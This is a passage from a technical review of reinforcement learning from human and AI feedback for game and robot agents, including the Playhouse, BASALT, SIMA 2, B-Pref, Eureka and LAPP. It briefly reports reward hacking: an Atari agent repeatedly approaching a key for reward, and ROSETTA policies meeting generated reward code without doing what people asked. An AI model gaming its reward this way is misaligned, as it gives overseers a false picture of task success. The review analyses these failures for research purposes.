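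People then played the setter with the trained agent. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent's view, took control when the agent was failing, finished the task, and handed control back. These sessions produced examples of the agent's typical mistakes, each followed by a correction.

### Marking progress within one episode

Two clips of a hopper are easy to compare because both show the same task, but two sessions in the Playhouse differ in the layout of the house, the conversation and the tasks. If the agent counts the bananas correctly in one session and builds half a tower in the other, there is no sensible way to say which session is better. Researchers could ask for the same task twice from the same starting layout, but that is hard to arrange outside a simulator, and long sessions would still become different as they went on.

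Abramson and colleagues therefore asked people to judge moments within a single session. Annotators scrolled through a recording and placed a positive mark where the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward it, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For the instruction to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom both earn positive marks, while picking up a different object or knocking things over earns a negative one. Annotators also marked what the solver said, and a relevant question such as "The white or the red one?" counted as progress.

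Annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. At five minutes per episode, the recordings total roughly 30,000 hours, compared with the five hours that contractors watched for each Atari agent in 2017. Most episodes had only one annotator.

### The reward model

The reward model reads everything the solver has seen and heard up to a given moment and outputs a single number, the utility U. A positive mark means that the person prefers the later moment to the earlier one, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies to two moments of one episode instead of two separate clips:

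P(later moment preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(later) − U(earlier)))

The software takes pairs of moments from an episode and checks the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, the loss is −ln P, which pushes the later utility up and the earlier one down.
- If all are negative, the loss is −ln(1 − P), which does the reverse.
- If there are no marks, the loss is proportional to the square of the difference, which keeps the two utilities close together.
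- If the marks are mixed, the software skips the pair.

If the model gives a utility of 0.5 to the moment before the agent picks up an object and 2.5 to the moment after, the predicted probability that a person prefers the later moment is 88%. A positive mark between the two moments then produces a loss of 0.13. If the mark is negative because the agent picked up the wrong object, the loss is 2.13, and training reduces the difference between the two utilities.

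The model also has to learn that the same movement can be right for one request and wrong for another. So for about a third of the episodes, the software created an artificial failure by swapping in an instruction, or something the solver said, from another episode.

### Rewards that add up to the change in utility

During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

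reward = U(next) − U(now)

With invented utilities, an attempt to put the duck on the shelf might go like this:

| Moment | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | |
| Picks up the duck | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Drops it | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Picks it up again | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Puts it on the shelf | 2.0 | +1.0 |

The rewards sum to 2.0, the final utility minus the initial one, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. Dropping the duck and picking it up again therefore adds no reward overall. This should discourage the kind of reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari, where an agent could collect reward by walking towards a key over and over. In the Playhouse, walking away would lose the reward gained by approaching. However, the model's utility depends on the whole episode so far, so the second pick-up may not get the same value as the first, and the rewards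 may not cancel exactly.

The agent also discounts later rewards, with γ set at 0.96, so a gain 17 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. This favours quick progress but makes the agent short-sighted. Abramson and colleagues note that the marks themselves can add to this, because people find it easiest to judge what has just happened and every mark counts equally. If annotators often mark an action as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

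A simpler reward model, which predicted the marks directly and used them as rewards, also improved on imitation but did significantly worse than the utility model.

### Practising with a recorded setter

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than live setters could provide, so the software uses recorded sessions instead. For each one, it restores the house to its original layout and replays the setter's movements and messages step by step while the agent acts freely. The reward model then scores the result. The agent continues to train on recordings of human solvers throughout.

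Because a recording cannot react, the agent cannot learn real back-and-forth conversation from it. If the agent asks which ball the setter means, the replayed setter carries on as before. The agent also practises only requests that somebody has already made. Abramson and colleagues tried replacing the recording with a second agent trained to imitate setters. The resulting solvers did as well with live people as those trained with recordings, but worse on a set of difficult instructions.

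### How the agent compared with people

In the main test, people played the setter live, gave an average of 3.5 instructions per session, and judged whether the solver had succeeded. The agent trained with feedback succeeded 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, so human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, and took less time. People had the highest success rate both at following instructions and at answering questions.

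A harder test used 162 situations from sessions in which setters had tried to make the agent fail. Each agent continued each situation ten times, and people watched the recordings and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The agent trained with feedback again beat the imitation agent, and also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

The researchers also trained agents on written rewards for six tasks, such as lifting a named object, counting, and putting one object next to another. These agents did well on the six tasks but badly on the 162 situations. The agent trained with feedback never received the written rewards, yet it succeeded at putting one object next to another about twice as often as the imitation agent.

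This result supports using human judgements for open-ended requests, but the comparison is uneven. The agents with written rewards practised six kinds of computer-generated instruction, while the agent trained on human judgements practised requests that people had made up in their own words. Some of its advantage must come from that variety rather than from the source of the reward. The two effects are hard to separate in practice, because nobody could write a reward function for every request people thought of.

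### Building towers

The agent outscored people when the researchers concentrated on one skill and repeated the whole cycle of feedback and training:

1. People asked the imitation agent to build towers, often from particular objects or in a particular place, in 55,000 new episodes.
2. Annotators marked progress and mistakes, and a reward model trained on the marks was used to train the first-round agent.
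3. People gave tower requests to the first-round agent in another 66,000 episodes, which annotators also marked.
4. The reward model trained on both sets of marks, and the second-round agent trained on the updated model.

Human judges then rated attempts at tower requests that the researchers had kept out of training. Google DeepMind gives these success rates:

| Builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
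| Imitation agent | 28% |
| First-round agent | 57% |
| People | 61% |
| Second-round agent | 72% |

This is good evidence that human feedback can make an agent better than the people it first learned to imitate. People provided both the labels and the final judgments. The second round also mattered, because the first-round agent still performed slightly worse than people. The towers it built gave annotators new successes and mistakes to mark, just as new clips had corrected the reward model in Pong.

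The agent beat average players, presumably drawn from the hundreds of participants in the project, not specialists in virtual construction. Abramson and colleagues do not report how much practice these players had or how many attempts each percentage is based on, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 11-point lead is. The players failed almost four times in ten, although human solvers succeeded at about 96% of requests in the live test. Stacking virtual objects through a computer interface is probably awkward, and the same people would have little trouble with real blocks. The agent's advantage may therefore come mostly from handling the controls better.

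The skill also took a lot of time to teach. If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the time spent marking the recordings.

Abramson and colleagues write that their agents beat the average human player "in some tested interactions", but the towers are the only example they describe. The appendix lists the prompts and the 162 test instructions and compares versions of the agent, but it gives no human success rates for other interactions. A chart of the six scripted tasks includes human scores for reference, though the researchers do not identify any where the agent did better. They also made a preliminary attempt to repeat the cycle for naming objects, and suggest that question-answering gains less from this training than physical tasks do.

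### BASALT, a Minecraft contest with human judges

The BASALT contest, held in 2021 and 2022 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, used Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. It set four tasks without a written reward: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up two matching farm animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style without damaging anything. Teams received recordings of people doing the tasks. Judges watched videos of two players attempting the same task and chose the better player, and the organisers converted these choices into ratings, much as in chess.

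Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the best entries of the first year succeeded far less often than people even at finding a cave, which was meant to be the easiest task.

That year's third-placed team adapted the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues, but ran out of time to collect human preferences. Its software instead labelled the clips by rule, ranking a person's clip above an agent's, an agent's above random play, and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model learned to predict these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation. A model can probably tell a person's clip from an agent's by how smoothly the camera moves, without learning anything about the task.

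In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a large model that already knew how to move around in Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, list the ratings, averaged over the four tasks. The table shows the two leading entries, two that were designed to learn from preferences, and the players included for comparison:

| Player | Method | Rating |
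|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | Human | 2.43 |
| Expert 1 | Human | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Hand-written scripts, object detectors and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying actions from similar moments in recordings | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and human preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and preferences | −0.38 |
| Random | Random actions | −1.35 |

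The winner came closest to the experts on the waterfall, scoring 1.21 against their 1.94 and 2.42. In their text, Milani and colleagues give the winner's overall score as 2.09, which contradicts their table but would still be below both experts.

The two experts co-wrote *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released the contest's data, so they knew exactly what the tasks required. Independent judges, 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, made the 3,049 comparisons in that dataset. Expert players are harder to match than the average players in the Playhouse, but they beat the contest entries by so much that less experienced people might well have done so too.

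The two teams that used preferences did no better than plain behavioural cloning, but the method had little chance to work under the contest's limits. When the organisers retrained the leading entries, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing on one graphics processor for all four tasks combined. By comparison, DeepMind's tower builder had thousands of hours of interaction for a single skill.

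### Recent agents in 3D worlds

Newer agents start from large pretrained models and come much closer to human performance. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes a version of the Gemini model that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. A user tells it what to do, such as chopping down a tree or finding a campfire. In the games it trained on, the agent succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as people experienced with those games.

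The human scores depend heavily on the time limits, some as short as three seconds. People often ran out of time because they were slow to start, the connection lagged, or the controls were fiddly. They did better without the limits, so part of the agent's near-human result reflects how fast it operates the controls. The agent was still clearly behind people in combat and gathering resources.

The SIMA Team compared the agent with newcomers on their first attempts in two games the agent had not trained on. The newcomers succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game. The team considers the agent close to that level but cautions against drawing strong conclusions, since people mostly failed by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

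Human preferences played a small part in this training. Most of the data was recorded human play, which the agent learned to imitate. It then practised tasks for which a program could check success. People judged videos to evaluate the agent and to calibrate reward models. Unlike the Playhouse training, however, the main reinforcement learning stage did not use a reward model fitted to human preferences.

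In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 did eventually achieve a higher average score than people with at least several hours' experience of the game. Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on those scored attempts. At first it reached the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually passed all of them. The researchers had adjusted Gemini's scoring instructions to agree with a small set of human preferences, so people influenced the reward indirectly. But Gemini also scored the final comparison, and only the agent had trained on Gemini's scores. This makes the result weaker evidence than the tower result, which people judged.

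By October 2026, agents could also finish Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They succeeded in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after dying 605 times. Faldor and colleagues compare this with a median of 45 hours for human players and a speedrun record of under seven minutes. The agents had the advantage of working as a team, and their combined playing time was about 109 hours. They also played on Easy difficulty and wrote programs to control their characters instead of using a screen and keyboard.

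These were general-purpose coding agents with no special training for Minecraft, and nobody gave them feedback during the run. Defeating the dragon takes much longer than any BASALT task, but the game's server records whether it has happened, while it does not record whether a new house matches the rest of the village.

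## Scripted teachers and AI models in place of human labellers

Most research on learning from preferences uses a scripted teacher, which answers the questions from a written reward. This requires a task whose outcome a program can check, such as killing the Ender Dragon in Minecraft. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposition and Foresight* that an unsolved real-world problem has no such teacher, and they recruited 18 users for a study comparing simulated teachers with people.

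### Why researchers use scripts

The most obvious reason to replace human labellers is the time they need. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from PEBBLE's developers and Anca Dragan, ran each method ten times per setting, with at least 10,000 labels per run on the robot-arm tasks. At the 2017 contractors' pace, ten such runs would take a person at least 83 hours. A second method would need new labels, because each agent produces its own clips.

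Scripted teachers also make results easier to score and repeat. A scripted teacher bases its answers on a known reward function, so researchers can score the agent with that same function. They cannot observe a person's reward function, so they have no exact test of whether an agent has learned what that person wanted. Another laboratory can also run the same script and get answers by the same rule, whereas a new group of people may interpret the instructions differently.

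### Teachers that make mistakes

If clip A earned 30 points of written reward and clip B earned 28, the basic scripted teacher picks A every time. People are less reliable, so Lee and colleagues wrote five imperfect versions. Two of them come from a more general form of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = e^(β × S(A)) / (e^(β × S(A)) + e^(β × S(B)))

S = γ^(H−1) × r₁ + γ^(H−2) × r₂ + … + r_H

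Here r₁ to r_H are the written rewards for the H steps of a clip. The setting β controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. The teacher guesses at random when β is 0, and its error rate approaches zero as β grows without limit. If γ is below 1, later steps count for more.

| Teacher | How it differs from the perfect one | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws its answer from the formula's probabilities | β = 1 |
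| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below δ | δ varies |
| Undecided | Answers "tie" if the totals differ by less than δ | δ varies |

The threshold δ rises as the agent improves:

δ = 0.1 × (clip length / episode length) × the agent's average return

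If an agent averages 400 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 20 points on average and δ is 2, so the skipping teacher refuses a question only if both clips earn less than 2 points, a tenth of the average. For the short-sighted teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight.

The random teacher makes fewer errors as the gap between the two clips' total rewards grows. With totals of 30 and 28, it picks the worse clip 12% of the time, but with totals of 30 and 20 it does so only about once in 22,000 questions. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The random teacher's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which clip is better, but it would almost eliminate this teacher's errors, so the same β can produce quite different error rates on different tasks.

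Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO on two-legged and four-legged walkers and on a robot arm that had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers but often did poorly with the mistaken and random ones. The researchers report the results for each teacher only in charts and don't comment on the short-sighted teacher.

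On the four-legged walker, the undecided and skipping teachers produced better agents than the perfect teacher. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher cannot call a tie, so it must pick a winner even when two clips are almost identical, and the reward model then learns to treat a trivial difference as meaningful.

The team also tried softening the labels, so that the reward model treated each answer as 95% certain, but this made little difference on the two-legged walker with the teacher that made mistakes. Christiano and colleagues used a similar allowance for mistakes in 2017 but never tested it separately.

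Researchers still use these teachers. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy preferences, repeats their definitions and the threshold setting of 0.1. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning*, used the random teacher and added wrong answers at rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. Both their method and an existing one performed worse as the error rate rose, but theirs was less affected. Their method sorts the agent's attempts by a simple measure of success and trains the reward model to rank the successful ones higher. In a nail-hammering task, the resulting agent outperformed one trained directly on the written reward. But the method relies partly on a success measure that somebody has to code, so its robustness can't be attributed to learning from preferences alone.

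### Crowdsourced labels

The largest test with real people is Uni-RLHF, whose Atari results appear above. Yuan and colleagues collected labels for 30 tasks in total, covering more than 15 million steps of recorded behaviour.

The researchers tested their quality checks on a driving task in which a car turns left across traffic. Experts from the team first labelled 300 clips. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 clips under each of three conditions: with written instructions only, with the experts' worked examples added, and with a filter for inaccurate workers added as well. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with the experts reached 98%. Some of that agreement is guaranteed, because the filter removes workers who disagree with the experts. The result therefore shows that screened workers can apply the researchers' standard, but not that people would agree on what good driving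 is without guidance or screening.

The next table shows scores on simulated robots, where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert agent. The policies learned from fixed recordings with an algorithm called IQL, and each score averages three runs per dataset.

| Tasks | Written reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
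| A four-legged robot in mazes (6 datasets) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| A robot hand using a pen, door or hammer (9 datasets) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

On average, human labels did about as well as scripted ones on the walking tasks and slightly worse on the others, but individual results varied widely. On one set of hopper recordings, the same human labels led to a score of 87.1 with an ordinary reward network and 22.7 with a transformer. The choice of network mattered far more on those recordings than whether the labels came from a person or a program.

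With a different algorithm, CQL, the robot hand scored 2.1 with the written reward, 40.2 with human labels and 42.4 with scripted ones. The scripted labels were computed from the same written reward and produced a similar gain, so the improvement must come from the process of learning a reward, not from people noticing something the written reward had missed. Learning a reward may help because the learned rewards have a more convenient scale.

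The driving tasks give better evidence for human judgement. Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward for these tasks with eight factors, including several penalties. On the left turn, policies trained on human labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for the written reward. Across all three driving tasks, the averages were 71% for human labels, 63% for scripted labels and 70% for the written reward. Yuan and colleagues also describe the human-labelled policy as more cautious and more inclined to follow the rules. They suggest that scripted labels are short-sighted, which is plausible here because a script counts only the reward earned within a clip, while a person can see that a car is likely to get into trouble later.

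In another experiment, workers compared clips of a walker on five qualities, including how human its movement looked. A user could then change the walker's speed and torso height while it walked. A scripted teacher could compare clips on speed and height, but it could judge how human the movement looked only if somebody first wrote a formula for it.

### Eureka and rewards written by people

A language model can also take over the work of writing the reward function. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 for this in a loop:

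1. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code, without its reward function, and a short description of the task. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. An agent trains on each function, and the software scores the agents with the task's own measure of success.
3. The software returns the best function to GPT-4, with figures showing how each part of that reward changed during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of it.

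Each search lasts five rounds, and the team ran five searches per task, for up to 400 reward functions. They tested the method on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. The "human" in their charts is the reward function that came with each task, written by the researchers who designed it. For nine of the tasks, the team reported

human-normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

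where all three terms are the performance of trained agents. "Method" used Eureka's reward, "human" used the researchers' reward, and "sparse" used only the bare measure of success. Suppose the task is to run fast, and the three agents reach 8, 6 and 2 metres per second respectively. The score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5, so Eureka's reward gained one and a half times as much over the bare measure as the researchers' reward did. This looks like the Atari formula, but the sparse reward has replaced random play and a piece of code has replaced the player.

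A method that performs exactly as well as the researchers' reward scores 1 if that reward beats the sparse one, but −1 if it does worse.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine of these tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the reported figure appears to include ties.

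Ma and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which should have helped the humans. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it could test hundreds of candidates against the same measure that decided the final result. The human-written rewards were probably not the best that people could write, since the paper cites a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning practitioners called their own reward functions sub-optimal.

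Writing a better reward than a human designer doesn't show that the trained policy outperforms people at the task, because the designer never performs it. Eureka's reward helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen for many turns in a row. The hand first practised turning the pen to random positions and then trained on the spinning sequence, and it couldn't complete a single turn without both stages. The result shows that GPT-4 could write a useful reward for a difficult skill, but the researchers compared the hand with other trained policies, not with people.

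Ma and colleagues also started GPT-4's search from human-written rewards. On every task they tried, the result was better than either the original reward or Eureka alone. They suspect that designers know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

In a further test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and these descriptions replaced the automatic figures. Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then compared the result with Eureka's original runner. A large majority preferred the new runner, which was slightly slower but had a safer, more stable gait. The written measure rewards speed, so it would have ranked the original runner higher.

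### People choosing between a model's rewards

In-Context Preference Learning, the method behind the humanoid jump in *ICPL*, removes Eureka's access to the success measure. In each round, a judge picks the best and worst of six videos, one for each reward function, and the language model uses those choices to write the next six functions. Finding the best video takes five comparisons and finding the worst takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner takes another four, so *ICPL* counts 49 comparisons per experiment.

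In the main tests, a script made the comparisons using the hidden score. On the simulated ant, the GPT-4 method scored 12.0 with 49 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 8.5 with 15,000. On a five-fingered hand that had to turn an object, the GPT-4 method scored 13.2 and PEBBLE 0.2. But much of this advantage came from what GPT-4 already knew. When it wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback, the best scores were 9.4 for the ant and 9.5 for the hand, still higher than PEBBLE's.

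The researchers then repeated five tasks with human volunteers who had no experience of them, which gives one of the few direct measurements of the gap between a script and a person. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Task | No feedback | Script chooses | Person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
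| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |

When people made the choices instead of the script, the improvement was about two thirds as large on the ant, a third as large on the Shadow Hand, and less than a tenth as large on the humanoid. On the quadcopter, people did as well as the script. These figures are rough because each is the best of five experiments and results varied a lot. The human experiments also used GPT-4o, a newer model than the GPT-4 used in the scripted ones, so the difference between the last two columns isn't due only to the judge.

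The choice of tasks probably makes human labellers look better than they would across the whole set. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because a viewer couldn't tell from the video whether it was obeying. A scripted teacher can easily judge that task because it has access to the commands. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while the agents trained.

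Annotators in *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, had more freedom. Recruited through the freelance site Upwork, they watched a simulated arm and asked in their own words for whatever they wanted next, such as "Actually red" or a request to slow down. GPT-4o interpreted each request in context and divided the task into stages, and a second model, o1-mini, wrote the reward code. The annotator then chose among the trained policies, so people supplied both the requests and the final judgement, and the models only translated the requests into rewards.

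Across 116 requests, the policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and annotators' satisfaction rose after 86% of the requests. A policy succeeded if it met the condition in the generated code, which might not be what the person asked for. Only 66% of the policies people chose had the highest success rate among the options.

One annotator asked the arm to push a ball to a spot beside a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and placed it there, but the annotator chose one that pushed it gently and ineffectively and had a success rate of zero. That person cared more about pushing than about where the ball ended up. In another common failure, the models mostly ignored an oddly worded request and returned almost the same reward as before. The new policy succeeded by the code's standard without doing anything the person had asked. Srivastava and colleagues could detect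 both cases only because they asked people for their views as well as measuring success.

### Language models as judges

*LAPP* replaces the person who compares clips with a language model. Jian, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini numerical records of a robot's movement, such as its speed, height, tilt and which feet were touching the ground. They used numbers because the models available to them were slow, expensive and poor at following fine detail in video. The prompt described the desired behaviour and suggested criteria, and the model selected which to prioritise at each stage of training. Early on, for instance, it could rank a robot that stood up above one that lay down.

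A reward model learned from these answers, with an allowance for 15% of them being random. The robot then trained on a combination of two rewards:

reward = written reward + β × predicted preference reward

The setting β was 1 for most tasks and 50 for the backflip, whose hand-written reward contained some large terms. GPT-4o mini supplied all the preferences, but people still wrote one reward function and the criteria in the prompt. A full training run cost about $3 in model fees.

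The added preferences raised success from 92% to 99% on a two-handed kettle task and from 91% to 97% on passing a ball between hands. They also let the researchers control a four-legged robot's style. The robot took 4.54 steps per second when asked for quick steps and 1.67 when asked for slow ones, compared with 2.78 when trained on the written reward alone.

The most difficult test was a backflip by a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The robot trained with LAPP rotated the full 360 degrees and landed. The average maximum rotation was 49.0 degrees with the written reward alone and 52.8 with a reward from Eureka. In all three cases, training included practice at jumping straight up, some attempts that started in mid-air, and a lighter body. Jian and colleagues describe the backflip as unachievable with human-designed rewards, but they also cite earlier work that achieved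 it with a separate handmade reward for each of five stages. The preferences saved a specialist from having to design those rewards.

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can judge camera images. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), a model such as Gemini or GPT-4 Vision receives two images and a written goal. It first describes how well each image meets the goal, then uses that description to choose the better one. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same procedure to pairs of images from stored recordings and discards pairs in which the model finds no difference. In both methods, the model supplies every preference. A single image can show whether a drawer is open but not how smoothly the arm opened it.

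An older approach skips the comparison and computes a reward directly. One network turns the written goal into a list of numbers, another does the same for the image, and the reward measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

reward = (text · image) / (length of text × length of image)

*Preference VLM* (2025) shows the weakness of replacing human labellers with a vision-language model. The reward should rise steadily over a recording of an expert doing a robot-arm task, but it followed the expert's progress only loosely. The paper proposes adjusting the model with human feedback, which brings people back into the process. These experiments all used models that are now well out of date, and current ones may judge images and video much more precisely.

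### Agreement with code and agreement with people

Scripted teachers are well suited to testing learning algorithms. Ten runs per setting with identical rules give a clearer comparison of how many answers each method needs than a single run with one contractor, who may tire. The Uni-RLHF averages also suggest that scripted results are a reasonable guide to human ones when workers have clear instructions that match the written reward.

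But a perfect score with a scripted teacher only shows that the method recovered a reward function somebody had already written. The benchmark's usual measure divides the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the written reward. That reward may be wrong. In the drone study, the person who wrote the reward agreed with it on only 60.7% of pairs, so a method could reproduce it exactly and still train the drone to fly in a way that person disliked.

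Scripted errors are also easier to overcome than human ones. The mistaken teacher's errors are independent, so they tend to cancel out. If five such teachers answered the same question, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The Atari contractors mislabelled pairs at a similar rate, 5–10%, but some of their errors came from a shared misconception, such as valuing a hit on the ball above a point. No B-Pref teacher simulates this kind of misconception. Five people who share one will give the same wrong answer, and collecting more labels will only reinforce that error in the reward model.

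Unlike a scripted teacher, a language model can judge qualities that nobody has coded. However, one model usually gives all the answers in an experiment, so its errors are likely to repeat. LAPP allows for random answers but not for a consistent bias. The backflip and step-rate results are convincing because the researchers could measure rotation and count steps without relying on the model. They can check the model's judgement of a quality such as a natural-looking gait only by asking people.

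For such a check, a researcher can train with scripted or model-generated labels, show people a sample of the same pairs, and report how often the answers match. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, 1,000 answers would take one person only 50 to 83 minutes.
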